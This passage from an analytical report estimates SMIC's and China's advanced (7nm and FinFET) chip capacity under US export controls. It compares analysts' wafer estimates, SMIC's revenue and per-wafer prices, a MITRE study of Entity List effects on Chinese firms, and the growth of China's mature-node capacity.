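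Jones's figure of 70,000 wafers a month looks too high for SMIC's budget, which he put at $10 billion. That is about $143,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity, while SMIC's own plan works out at about $259,000. Jones also said that SMIC had not yet bought any significant equipment, so it still had to build almost all of that capacity in under three years.

The two numbers may have the same origin. Caixin's *Leading Chipmaker Ramps Up Next-Generation Production as Investors Buy In* (2020) described a plan for two 14nm lines "with monthly capacity of 35,000 wafers", which could mean 35,000 for each line. But the circular, a legal document, gives 35,000 for all of SMIC South, so the lower number is the safer benchmark.

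### SMIC's FinFET lines up to the end of 2020

SMIC began volume production at 14nm in the last quarter of 2019. Sheng Linghai, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Caixin that the company had processed about 1,000 wafers that quarter, or roughly 330 a month. This was the output of a new line, whose capacity was probably higher.

Capacity reached 6,000 wafers a month by June 2020. In SMIC's *Annual Report 2020*, the chairman said the company had installed FinFET capacity of 15,000 wafers "as planned". He didn't give a wafer size, and the report counts in 8-inch equivalents unless it specifies otherwise. By that convention, 15,000 would be only about 6,700 12-inch wafers, barely more than in June. The chairman probably meant 12-inch wafers, because SMIC expected to spend about $2 billion at SMIC South that year, which would be a lot for such a small increase.

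The listing can't have had much effect on that result, because it came on 18 December, when most of the machines must already have been in place. But the chairman warned in his letter that equipment would take longer to arrive in 2021 and that capacity might grow more slowly than expected.

SMIC was also far behind Jones's forecast before the listing could have slowed it. To reach 70,000 wafers a month by the end of 2021, it would have had to add 55,000 in a year, after adding at most 15,000 in 2020. The listing therefore explains little of SMIC's shortfall by 2021. The EUV block may explain some of it, and Jones's optimism probably explains more.

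### High and low estimates for 2025

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) cites industry sources who spoke to researchers in December 2024. They said that SMIC had enough immersion DUV scanners to produce 85,000 FinFET wafers a month across two sites, SN1 for 14nm chips and SN2 for 7nm and 5nm, according to a passage reproduced by the industry forum SemiWiki. SMIC had reportedly acquired the scanners before the Dutch controls took effect in 2023. In another passage, quoted in Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, the sources said that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7nm by the end of 2025.

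Two estimates from 2025 are close to that target. In June the investment bank Jefferies predicted that SMIC would have "nearly 50,000" wafers a month of advanced capacity that year across Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing, according to The National (2025). In September Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative.

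Other estimates are less than half as high. Morgan Stanley forecast capacity at 7nm and below of 22,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 42,000 in 2026, according to *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips*. Two people told Nikkei that China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of "relatively advanced" chips and wanted to reach 100,000 in one to two years. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* doesn't give the period these figures cover, but other outlets have taken them as monthly. TrendForce's summary, *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), dates the story to February 2026.

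UBS's estimate is the hardest to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes a note in which UBS said the "combined capacity expansion" of several advanced factories could be 50,000–60,000 wafers a month or more in 2026, up from 30,000–50,000 in 2025. Tom's Hardware treats the 2025 range as China's total capacity at 28nm and 22nm or below, but "expansion" could also mean capacity added each year. UBS also said China was aiming for 150,000–160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. If the yearly figures are totals, China would have to add roughly 100,000 in 2027 alone to reach that target. If they are additions, China would add 80,000–110,000 across 2025 and 2026, which is believable only if many of those wafers are for 28nm or 22nm chips.

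### Advanced factories outside SMIC

SMIC was still the only Chinese company making 7nm chips in March 2026, when Reuters reported that Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, was preparing to become the second. Two people told Reuters that Huali planned an initial capacity of "a few thousand wafers per month" by the end of the year (Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, 2026). Huawei was helping with the process, and the Chinese AI chip designer Biren was already using the line to make a prototype chip, the last step before mass production.

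Huali's 7nm line is at its Fab 6, which otherwise makes 28nm and 22nm chips. Hua Hong's listed company has been buying Huali's Fab 5, a mature-chip factory, and regulators approved the deal in July 2026, according to TrendForce. If Fab 6 stays outside the listed company, its capacity may not appear in that company's accounts.

Huawei-linked factories could add much more capacity, or almost none. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of the year and two more would open in 2026. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025), the three plants at full production could together exceed the current output of SMIC's comparable lines. It was unclear who owned them, and Huawei denied planning its own factories, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to triple AI chip output*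 (2025). Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs them.

Little evidence yet suggests that the plants have reached that scale. Six months later, Nikkei described PengXinWei, a Huawei-linked chipmaker in southern China, as a base for research and pilot lines. Another, Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023, was still aiming to make chips finer than 10nm. In August 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still called SMIC China's only 7nm-class foundry. That description doesn't rule out a factory that makes such chips only for Huawei, since the term "foundry" refers to a chipmaker that sells to outside customers.

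The table brings the figures together. "Estimated" includes forecasts, and wafers are 12-inch unless marked otherwise.

| Date | Wafers per month | What the figure covers | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2019 | About 330 | SMIC's 14nm output | Estimated | Gartner, in Caixin |
| June 2020 | 6,000 | SMIC South, 14nm | Company-reported | SMIC |
| No date (set by June 2020) | 35,000 | SMIC South, 14nm and below | Planned | SMIC |
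| End of 2020 | 15,000 (wafer size not stated) | SMIC's installed FinFET capacity | Company-reported | SMIC |
| Q4 2021 | 70,000 | SMIC, 14nm, 10nm and 7nm | Estimated in 2019 | IBS, in Shilov |
| December 2024 | 85,000 | What SMIC's scanners could support, 14nm and below | Estimated | CSIS |
| End of 2025 | 50,000 | SMIC, 7nm | Planned | CSIS, in Wccftech |
| 2025 | Nearly 50,000 | SMIC, "advanced" nodes | Estimated | Jefferies, in The National |
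| End of 2025 | 45,000 | SMIC, 7nm and below | Estimated | Patel and colleagues |
| 2025 | 30,000–50,000 | Several "advanced" factories, total or added | Estimated | UBS, in Tom's Hardware |
| 2025 | 22,000 | 7nm and below | Estimated | Morgan Stanley |
| February 2026 | Under 20,000 | China's output of "relatively advanced" chips | Estimated | Nikkei Asia |
| 2026 | 42,000 | 7nm and below | Estimated | Morgan Stanley |
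| 2026 | 50,000–60,000 or more | Several "advanced" factories, total or added | Estimated | UBS, in Tom's Hardware |
| 2026 | 60,000 | SMIC, 7nm and below | Estimated | Patel and colleagues |
| End of 2026 | A few thousand | Huali, 7nm | Planned | Dawn |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates differ partly because they count different chips. SMIC's 2020 figures start at 14nm, while most of the recent ones start at 7nm. A few analysts count only wafers for AI chips, which gives a much smaller number. Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that the bank expects SMIC to be able to make at most 18,000 wafers of AI chips a month by 2027. SMIC's total advanced capacity could still be much larger, since it would include phone processors.

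Counts of finished AI chips cause similar confusion. The National contrasts Jefferies' 50,000 wafers with the US government's forecast of at most 200,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025, but the two figures don't conflict. Each Huawei Ascend 910C contains two processor chips, so 200,000 of them need 400,000 processor chips. At 36 working chips per wafer, as in the earlier example of a large AI chip at 40% yield, that takes only about 1,000 wafers a month.

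Definitions don't explain the whole gap, since Morgan Stanley and Patel and colleagues both counted 7nm and below and still differed by a factor of two for 2025. Analysts also measure different stages of a factory's development. A company can own a scanner for years before it has a complete production line, and a complete line can take months to reach full output. CSIS's figure of 85,000 reflects only scanner ownership, while Nikkei's is closer to full output.

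Early in 2026, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so some of its machines might not be part of a production line that year. CSIS's sources had also said that SMIC needed more etching, deposition and inspection machines for its 7nm expansion.

Even a complete line's capacity depends on which node it produces. Because of multiple patterning, a 7nm wafer needs more scanner time than a 14nm one, so switching a line from 14nm to 7nm reduces the number of wafers it can process on the same machines. CSIS's figure of 85,000 would therefore fall if SMIC moved more of its production to finer nodes.

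Uncertain ownership also makes the estimates hard to compare. Patel and colleagues' figures cover SMIC but not Huawei's factories, while Nikkei's figure covers the whole country. SMIC doesn't describe any of its factories as advanced, according to an executive who spoke to Nikkei, although it has been copying its Shanghai process at its Beijing plants. An analyst who counts only the Shanghai factories would miss the Beijing lines. But Nikkei's figure covers the most factories and is still the lowest, so missing factories can't explain why it is below the others.

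### Which estimate is more likely

The lower estimates seem closer to what China was producing in early 2026, while the higher ones may better reflect the equipment SMIC had bought.

The higher estimates all date from before the end of 2025 and are close to the target of 50,000 that CSIS's sources described, so Jefferies and SemiAnalysis may partly have been repeating SMIC's plan. Nikkei's report came after the deadline, and Zhao's comments about unusable machines suggest why SMIC might have missed it.

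SMIC's expansion plans for 2026 also fit the lower estimates better. The Financial Times reported that the company intended to double its output of 7nm processors that year. Zhao told investors that SMIC would add about 40,000 12-inch wafers of monthly capacity in 2026 across all its nodes. Doubling from 20,000 would take half of that capacity, but doubling from 45,000 would take more than the whole planned increase. Morgan Stanley's forecast of growth from 22,000 to 42,000 is almost a doubling. This isn't conclusive, because SMIC could also make more processors by improving its yield.

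Demand provides another rough check. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough processors in 2025 for 1 million Ascend 910Cs, which have two processor chips each, and almost 500,000 of the older 910Bs, which have one. That comes to about 2.5 million chips, or just under 6,000 wafers a month at 36 working chips per wafer. If SMIC also made 50 million phone processors of 100 square millimetres that year, at about 550 working chips per wafer, they would take fewer than 8,000 wafers a month.

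The total is under 14,000, or about 27,000 if yields were half as good. With 45,000 wafers a month, SMIC would have had plenty left for other customers by the end of the year. Yet in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (July 2026) described SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. The shortage suggests that SMIC had fewer usable wafers than the higher estimates imply, that its yields were very poor, or that other customers' orders had grown very quickly.

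SMIC's results for the third quarter of 2026 don't settle how much advanced logic capacity China has built. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that Zhao said demand for AI-related chips had grown faster than expected. But his examples were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which mostly use mature processes.

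### The shortfall against the early plans

SMIC's target and Jones's forecast both include 14nm wafers, while the recent estimates mostly leave them out. A fair comparison has to add SMIC's 14nm capacity to the recent estimates, but nobody outside the company knows how much is left. SMIC had about 15,000 wafers a month of FinFET capacity at the end of 2020 and may have since converted some or all of it to 7nm. Adding 0–15,000 wafers a month to the estimates for the end of 2025 gives 20,000–35,000 for the low estimate and 45,000–60,000 for SemiAnalysis's high one.

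| Early benchmark | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's target of 35,000 | Between 43% below and level | 29–71% above |
| IBS forecast of 70,000 by late 2021 | 50–71% below | 14–36% below |

On the high estimate, SMIC has passed its own target of 35,000, so any slowdown shows up as a delay in reaching it. SMIC South's circular gave no deadline, but capacity rose from 6,000 to 15,000 in about seven months to the end of 2020, and at that rate SMIC would have reached the target around the spring of 2022. If capacity grew linearly from 15,000 at the end of 2020 to the high estimate for the end of 2025, SMIC passed the target between early 2023 and the spring of 2024, one to two years late. On the low estimate, SMIC either reached it almost four years late or still hadn't reached it by early 2026.

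These delays are rough estimates. SMIC may have installed machines unusually fast in 2020 because it expected restrictions, and assuming a slower, more normal pace would make the delays shorter. But the target covered only SMIC South, while the recent estimates include lines that SMIC built elsewhere. Counting only SMIC South's capacity would make the delays longer.

The target is also an imperfect guide to what SMIC would have built without the controls. The company set it before the AI boom, and the boom might have led it to build far more than 35,000. But SMIC would have had less reason to expand if Huawei had still been able to buy chips from TSMC. And a missed target doesn't show what caused the delay.

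The unused scanners are more direct evidence that a lack of other machines limited capacity. At the end of 2024, SMIC reportedly had enough scanners for 85,000 FinFET wafers a month. A year later, its complete lines could make no more than 60,000, even on the high estimate, so scanners for at least 25,000 wafers a month were either idle or making other chips. On the low estimate, the gap is at least 50,000. If CSIS's sources were right, a shortage of scanners did not limit SMIC's FinFET capacity. The shortage of etching, deposition and inspection machines that they described is a likelier reason, although SMIC might also have held some scanners in reserve.

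### Targets for 2027 and 2030

China's new targets are much larger than SMIC's 2020 plan. China wants 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, and one of Nikkei's sources said it aimed to add another 500,000 by 2030. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) reports that TSMC is heading for 100,000 wafers a month at its newest node alone. Together, the two Chinese targets would equal almost half of TSMC's total capacity at all nodes, which heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* puts at about 1.3 million wafers a month.

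If China started with 20,000 wafers a month, it would need another 80,000 to reach the first target of 100,000. That is twice what SMIC planned to add at all its nodes in 2026, so reaching the target in two years would take SMIC's entire expansion or a large contribution from Huali and the Huawei-linked factories. If China started with 45,000, it would need 55,000 more. If SMIC reached the 80,000 that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2027, the other companies would need to supply only 20,000.

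The first target would be easier to fund than the second. At SMIC South's 2020 budget of about $259,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, 80,000 wafers a month would cost about $21 billion and 500,000 about $130 billion. The actual cost would probably be higher, because a 7nm line needs more machines than a 14nm one. An executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei that fast expansion remained difficult "with so many equipment restrictions still in place". Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein, was more hopeful, saying Chinese toolmakers had made real progress outside lithography.

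### Records that could narrow the range

Several organisations hold information that would bring the estimates closer together, and some of it may become public:

- SMIC could report its FinFET capacity again, as it did for 2020. It may also have to publish another circular if SMIC South raises more money from connected investors.
- ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American toolmakers know which machines they have delivered to which factories. Their records would give an upper limit on the number of complete lines, although they would miss machines that buyers moved afterwards.
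- Chinese officials help decide how much advanced capacity each chip designer receives, according to Nikkei's sources, so they need a reasonably accurate count of what is available.
- Huawei's sales of phones and AI systems, combined with measurements of the chips inside them, would give a minimum for the number of wafers that SMIC has processed. The calculation needs a reliable yield figure, and analysts would have to leave out chips that Huawei obtained from TSMC.

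## What SMIC's revenue shows

SMIC no longer reports how many advanced wafers it can make, but as a listed company it publishes its revenue every quarter. Until early 2022 it also published the share that came from its finest process nodes. That share fell sharply at the end of 2020, mainly because SMIC lost a large customer under the US rule against Huawei, and it recovered in 2021. Total revenue more than doubled between 2020 and 2025. But SMIC makes mostly mature chips, so its revenue could have grown that much without a large increase in advanced production.

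### What revenue measures

A foundry's revenue from a node is the number of wafers it ships multiplied by the price per wafer. Revenue therefore tracks how much capacity customers are using, which can be well below what the factory could produce. It is also a poor guide to yield, because foundries usually charge by the wafer and the customer bears the cost of chips that don't work. SMIC's accounts leave out factories it doesn't own, including those linked to Huawei.

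Revenue is most useful alongside the utilisation rate, the share of a factory's capacity in use. A factory that can't buy machines should have full production lines and slow growth, while one that has lost a customer should have idle lines. Looking at both measures helps separate the effects of the equipment controls from those of the 2020 foundry rule, which stopped Huawei's orders. However, a ban on spare parts or repairs could also leave machines idle.

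### The advanced share from 2019 to 2021

SMIC (2020) reported its first revenue from 14nm wafers in its results for the last quarter of 2019. These wafers brought in 1.0% of wafer revenue, or about $8 million, and 28nm wafers brought in another 5.0%. The company then merged the two nodes into one category, which had reached 14.6% of wafer revenue by the third quarter of 2020, according to results published that November (SMIC, 2020).

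In the next quarter, the share fell back to about its level of a year earlier, according to SMM's *SMIC's fourth quarter profit increased by 202.1%* (2021). SMIC's annual report, *二零二一年年報* (2022), gives a share of 15% for all of 2021. The dollar amounts below are SMIC's percentages multiplied by its total revenue.

| Period | Most advanced category | Share of wafer revenue | Approximate revenue |
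|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2018 | 28nm | 5.4% | $40 million |
| Q3 2019 | 28nm | 4.3% | $32 million |
| Q4 2019 | 28nm and 14nm | 6.0% | $46 million |
| Q2 2020 | 28nm and 14nm | 9.1% | $78 million |
| Q3 2020 | 28nm and 14nm | 14.6% | $135 million |
| Q4 2020 | 28nm and 14nm | About 6% | About $50 million |
| 2021 (full year) | 28nm and FinFET | 15% | $750 million |
| From Q1 2022 | Not published | – | – |

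The category overstates advanced production because it includes 28nm, a mature node. In late 2018, before SMIC sold any 14nm wafers, 28nm made up 5.4% of wafer revenue. If its share was still about 5% in the third quarter of 2020, FinFET chips accounted for a little under 10%.

### Why the share fell in late 2020

The listing on 18 December 2020 probably doesn't explain the 9.4% fall in SMIC's revenue that quarter. On 11 November, SMIC had already forecast a fall of 10–12%, and the listing came with less than two weeks of the quarter left.

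The loss of Huawei's orders is a better explanation. The foundry rule cut Huawei off in September, just before the quarter began. In February 2021 Zhao Haijun told analysts that SMIC had "lost one of the biggest customer" and needed a quarter to switch to other products, according to SMIC's *Earnings Call Transcript*. He didn't name the customer, but the sales figures suggest it was Chinese. The share of revenue from customers in mainland China and Hong Kong fell from 69.7% in the third quarter of 2020 to 55.6% in the first quarter of 2021.

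Utilisation data support the same conclusion. SMIC told analysts that its FinFET lines had been running at a relatively low rate since the fourth quarter, while its mature lines were full. A shortage of machines would not explain why installed FinFET capacity was idle.

Equipment restrictions had begun to affect SMIC by then, starting with its investment. In November it cut its planned capital spending for 2020 from $6.7 billion to $5.9 billion, mainly because of export restrictions on some US machines and logistical delays. Those restrictions would have reduced the number of new lines without reducing orders for existing ones.

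SMM gives some weight to SMIC's own listing, saying it led customers to move their orders in panic. Some customers may have left early because they expected further sanctions. In SMIC's 2020 annual report, the chairman blamed the "U.S. Entity List and other restrictions" for forcing the company to change its mix of customers. That phrase could refer to SMIC's listing or Huawei's, since both companies were on the Entity List.

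The third-quarter share of 14.6% probably also exaggerates the fall, because Huawei had a strong incentive to collect as many chips as possible before the September deadline. Measured from the second quarter, the share fell from 9.1% to about 6%.

SMIC's subsequent plans show the effect of the 2020 listing more clearly. SMIC (2021) budgeted $4.3 billion for 2021, most of it for non-FinFET capacity. Zhao said that the company's FinFET capacity of 15,000 wafers a month was still far from achieving economies of scale, and that any further expansion would need export licences. In June 2022, Wu and Liu (2022), two analysts at a Chinese brokerage, wrote in *工艺及客户结构积极优化，推动中期盈利能力提升* that difficulty in getting equipment was limiting SMIC's 14nm expansion and that mass production below 10nm had also been significantly delayed.

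The recovery to 15% in 2021 is compatible with that account, because SMIC could have achieved it on lines it already had. Those lines could process 15,000 wafers a month, or 180,000 a year. At full capacity, a price of about $4,150 a wafer would have brought in the whole $750 million. The price needed was lower because part of that revenue came from 28nm.

### When SMIC stopped publishing the figures

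SMIC last broke down its revenue by node in the annual report it released on 26 April 2022. The quarterly results that SMIC (2022) published on 12 May instead split revenue between 8-inch and 12-inch wafers, even for the earlier quarters shown for comparison. The change came five months before the 2022 controls, so it can't have been a response to them.

Zhao said that SMIC makes 55nm, 40nm, 28nm and 22nm chips in the same factory, so wafer counts for each node are hard to compile and mean little in practice, according to Gizchina's *Global smartphone sales will drop by at least 200 million units* (2022). This is a fair reason to stop reporting the mature nodes separately, but it is less convincing for FinFET wafers, since SMIC had built its first FinFET lines in a dedicated joint venture. Because it is under US sanctions, SMIC also has an obvious reason to say little about its most sensitive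 production, though there is no direct evidence that this was the motive.

As a result, SMIC has published no figure for its advanced revenue in any quarter since the 2022 controls took effect.

### Total revenue since 2020

SMIC's revenue was $3.9 billion in 2020. The company forecast mid-to-high single-digit growth for 2021, assuming the listing would not seriously disrupt its operations. Revenue instead grew by 39%, to $5.44 billion, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *SMIC reports more than doubling of profit in 2021* (2022).

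SMIC's revenue reached $7.2 billion in 2022, fell to about $6.3 billion in 2023, then rose to about $8 billion in 2024 and $9.3 billion in 2025. *是时候重估中芯国际了* (Eastland, 2026), an analysis for the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives the figures for 2023 to 2025 or the growth rates and ratios used to calculate them. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC's revenue was a record $3.19 billion, close to its total for all of 2019.

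The one large fall in this series began just as the 2022 controls took effect. Revenue fell 23%, from $1,907 million in the third quarter of 2022 to $1,462 million in the first quarter of 2023. Weak demand is a more likely cause than the controls. In May 2022, SMIC had already described demand for consumer electronics as soft, and Zhao predicted that global smartphone sales would fall by at least 200 million. Its factories ran at 100.4% of their estimated capacity in the first quarter of 2022, but SMIC reported an average of 92% for the year, so some machines must have been idle in the later months.

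SMIC's quarterly revenue had risen to $2,207 million by the last quarter of 2024, well above its level before the controls. The controls may still have had an effect, because they restrict new machines. They would therefore reduce revenue mainly in later years, by preventing SMIC from building lines it could otherwise have filled.

### What revenue per wafer implies

Advanced wafers sell for several times as much as mature ones, so average revenue per wafer should rise as their share of a foundry's output grows. Eastland puts SMIC's average at $966 per 8-inch equivalent in the first half of 2026, or about $2,174 per 12-inch equivalent. TSMC's average was about $8,940, roughly four times as much. If SMIC's advanced wafers had sold at TSMC's average price, they could have made up at most 24% of its shipments, even if its mature wafers had brought in no revenue.

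SMIC's own average revenue per wafer has also changed little since early 2022, rising by only about 4%. Its quarterly results imply about $1,290 per 12-inch equivalent in late 2019, $1,450 in early 2021 and $2,080 in early 2022. The 43% rise from early 2021 to early 2022 happened during a worldwide chip shortage, and SMIC attributed it to higher prices as well as a better product mix. Either advanced wafers have not become a much larger part of SMIC's shipments since then, or falling prices for mature wafers have offset the effect on the average.

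A simple formula turns the average into an estimate of the advanced share of wafers:

advanced share = (average price − mature price) ÷ (advanced price − mature price)

SMIC shipped 5.4 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers in the first half of 2026, equal to 2.4 million 12-inch wafers, or 400,000 a month. The formula also uses two prices that SMIC doesn't publish. For advanced wafers, the table below gives results at TSMC's average price of $8,940 and at $5,000, to allow for cheaper 14nm wafers.

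The calculation uses mature-wafer prices of $1,500, $1,800 and $2,000. The lowest is roughly what SMIC earned per wafer in 2021 outside its FinFET and 28nm category. The higher two allow for price increases since then and a larger share of 12-inch production. For example, with a mature price of $1,800 and an advanced price of $8,940, the advanced share is $374 ÷ $7,140, or 5.2% of wafers.

| Assumed mature price | Advanced wafers a month at $5,000 each | Advanced wafers a month at $8,940 each |
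|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 77,000 (44% of wafer revenue) | 36,000 (37%) |
| $1,800 | 47,000 (27%) | 21,000 (22%) |
| $2,000 | 23,000 (13%) | 10,000 (10%) |

The range is too wide to settle the dispute over SMIC's capacity. The estimate depends most on the price assumed for mature-node wafers. Raising that price from $1,800 to $2,000 halves the estimate, and nobody outside the company knows the price that precisely.

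The calculation casts some doubt on the higher capacity estimates. If SMIC had shipped 45,000 advanced wafers a month, SemiAnalysis's estimate of its capacity at the end of 2025, and sold them at TSMC's average price, it would have earned only about $1,300 per mature wafer. That is the level of late 2019, before the shortage, though James reported that SMIC was raising its prices by August 2026. For the higher estimate to be right, SMIC would have to charge much less than TSMC's average for its advanced wafers or leave many of its lines idle. Morgan Stanley's 2025 estimate of 22,000 wafers a month gives a more believable mature-wafer price of $1,780.

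Eastland is cautious about drawing strong conclusions from SMIC's average revenue per wafer. The company doesn't report AI chip revenue separately, and the article attributes the recent rise in the average mainly to market conditions.

### What happened to other listed companies

SMIC is only one company, and nobody can observe what it would have earned without the controls. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) is a broader study by three economists at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. It estimates how being put on the Entity List changed Chinese companies' finances, using accounts for 2012 to 2024 from Orbis, a commercial database owned by Moody's. The economists found usable data for 149 of 1,227 listed Chinese firms.

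Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that the revenue of listed firms falls from 100 to 80 while that of similar unlisted firms rises from 100 to 110. The listed firms lost 20, but they would presumably have gained 10 without the listing, so the estimated effect is a loss of 30. This estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Albertson and colleagues tested this by comparing the groups before the listings and found no important difference.

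The United States listed these firms in different years, which complicates the comparison. A simple calculation might compare firms listed in 2021 with firms listed in 2019 that were already shrinking because of their own listing, and so hide part of the effect. The study uses a "staggered" version of the method, developed by Callaway and Sant'Anna, that avoids this. For firms listed in year *g*, it estimates the effect in a later year *t* as:

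effect = (average change among these firms from year *g* − 1 to year *t*) − (average change over the same years among firms still unlisted in year *t*)

It gives more weight to unlisted firms that resemble the listed ones, and then averages the results over all the years of listing.

On average, revenue fell by 58% relative to the comparison group, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. The revenue loss was 35% after one year and grew to 82% after five, though the five-year figure comes only from firms listed before 2020. Firms in electronics and computing lost revenue especially quickly. Solvency ratios did not change significantly, so the surviving firms got smaller but not noticeably closer to bankruptcy.

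The study measured revenue in logarithms, and large changes in logarithms differ from percentage changes. If the 58% figure was not converted, the actual average fall was about 44%, which is still large.

The results say less about advanced chip capacity than the headline number suggests:

- The study covers the Entity List. It does not cover controls on particular goods, such as the countrywide rules on chipmaking equipment.
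- Firms needed at least three years of data after their listing. The sample therefore leaves out companies that closed or stopped reporting, which could make the average loss look too small, and it leaves out the many firms listed in 2023 and 2024.
- A listed company may move business to a new, unlisted affiliate. Its own revenue would then fall even if the group as a whole lost nothing.
- Unlisted rivals may take over a listed firm's orders. Their growth would make the estimated effect larger, although China's total output might not have changed.

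### Why SMIC kept growing

SMIC's revenue rose by about 140% in the five years after its listing. That doesn't strictly contradict the study, which measures losses against what firms would otherwise have earned. But it is hard to believe that the listing cut SMIC's revenue by 58%. A cut that large would mean that SMIC would have earned about $22 billion in 2025 without the listing. To reach that, it would have had to grow by 41% a year for five years, slightly faster than in 2021, during the chip shortage.

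SMIC probably isn't in the sample. The paper mentions it as a prominent listed company but doesn't name the 149 firms. Their average revenue before listing was about 700 million yuan ($100 million), roughly a thirtieth of SMIC's. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the firms' revenues varied, was about 530 million yuan. Including even one year of SMIC's revenue would have pushed it above 700 million, unless the researchers trimmed extreme values.

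SMIC also faced milder terms than most listed Chinese firms. According to Albertson and colleagues, the United States presumes that it will refuse licences for the vast majority of these firms, but for SMIC it adopted that presumption only for the most advanced items. SMIC's total capacity, most of it for mature chips, grew by 37% in the two years after the listing.

The effect of a listing also depends on what the company imports. An electronics maker that relies on American chips needs new ones every month, so a listing can disrupt its sales almost at once. SMIC mainly needed machines, and the ones it already owned kept working. It also had close to $15 billion in cash to buy more at the end of 2020, almost four times that year's revenue.

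The largest difference may be in who buys from SMIC. Chinese customers provided 55.6% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2021 and 90.8% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ma. Quarterly sales to them rose from about $610 million to $2.9 billion, while sales to everyone else fell from about $490 million to $290 million. Part of that fall was SMIC's choice, since Zhao said it had shifted capacity towards Chinese customers because their demand was growing faster. Some of the growth in Chinese sales probably came from chip designers that the foundry rule and AI-chip controls had pushed towards a domestic manufacturer, so US policy as a whole may have increased SMIC's revenue.

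## The comparison with mature chips

SMIC's revenue can't show how fast China's advanced logic capacity would have grown without the equipment controls, but mature chips offer a possible benchmark. Many of the same companies make them under the same government, but with much freer access to foreign machines. SMIC's total capacity, most of it for mature chips, has roughly doubled since the end of 2020. Over about the same period, its advanced capacity grew by at most a third on the lowest estimate and tripled on a high one. Whether advanced capacity grew faster or slower than total capacity therefore depends on which estimate is right.

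### Why mature chips might serve as a benchmark

The reasoning is the same as in the difference-in-differences study of listed firms, with mature chips as the comparison group. Subsidies, wages and demand from Chinese customers affect both mature and advanced chips. If mature capacity doubled while advanced capacity grew by a third, something specific to advanced chips probably slowed their growth, and the restrictions on chipmaking machines are an obvious candidate.

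Both advanced and mature chips have had state support. China has invested more than 686 billion yuan (€87.5 billion) in the industry since 2014 through its "Big Fund", according to *Semiconductors*, an overview by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. Chinese policy classes 28nm as advanced, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) points out, so a programme to support advanced chips can pay for 28nm factories too.

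The industry's recent results broadly fit the argument. In *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, Hsiao (2026) concludes that Chinese foundries can now fill their factories, raise prices and make money at mature nodes. They remain behind in lithography, high-end metrology and the most advanced chips. But advanced chips are also harder to make, so some of that gap would exist even if China could buy any machine it wanted.

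### How fast mature capacity has grown

China made about 17% of the world's mature chips in 2015 and 31% at the end of 2023, according to *Thin Ice* (Goujon, Kleinhans and Gormley, 2024), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group. World capacity for these chips grew by 41.6% between 2015 and 2023, and more than half of the increase was in China, according to US industry figures in Global Neighbours' *U.S. to Hit Chinese Chips With New Tariffs in 2027*. (The Congressional Research Service gives the same 41.6% for 2020 to 2023, which looks like a mistake.) These figures imply that China's mature capacity grew about 2.6-fold in eight years, or 13% a year.

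Growth continued at about that rate. TrendForce (2024) forecast that world mature capacity would rise by 6% in 2025 and that Chinese foundries would account for about 70% of the increase. If China started with 34% of the total, its capacity would grow by about 12% and the rest of the world's by less than 3%.

TrendForce underestimated the increase. In *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023), it forecast that China's share of mature capacity would reach 33% by 2027. By the time Goujon and colleagues published in May 2024, it had raised that forecast to 39%. It later estimated that China had already made 34% of the world's mature chips in 2024.

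Other estimates of China's share are higher, partly because they cover different chips. The US Trade Representative projected that China would have about half the world's capacity for "foundational" logic chips by 2029, according to a law firm's summary, Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation on China's Targeting of the Semiconductor Industry* (2024). That projection excludes the analogue and power chips that make up much of the mature market. CSIS says China already has about half of all mature capacity, which is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's figures.

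| Year | China's share of the world total | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 17% | Mature chips | Goujon and colleagues |
| 2020 | 18% | 28–65nm chips | IC Insights, in Congressional Research Service |
| 2023 | 31% | Mature chips | Goujon and colleagues |
| 2023 | 31.5% | 28–65nm chips | IC Insights, in Congressional Research Service |
| 2024 | 34% | Mature chips | TrendForce, in Congressional Research Service |
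| 2025 | About half | Mature capacity | CSIS |
| 2027 | 33% (forecast in 2023) | Mature capacity | TrendForce |
| 2027 | 39% (forecast by 2024) | Mature capacity | TrendForce, in Goujon and colleagues |
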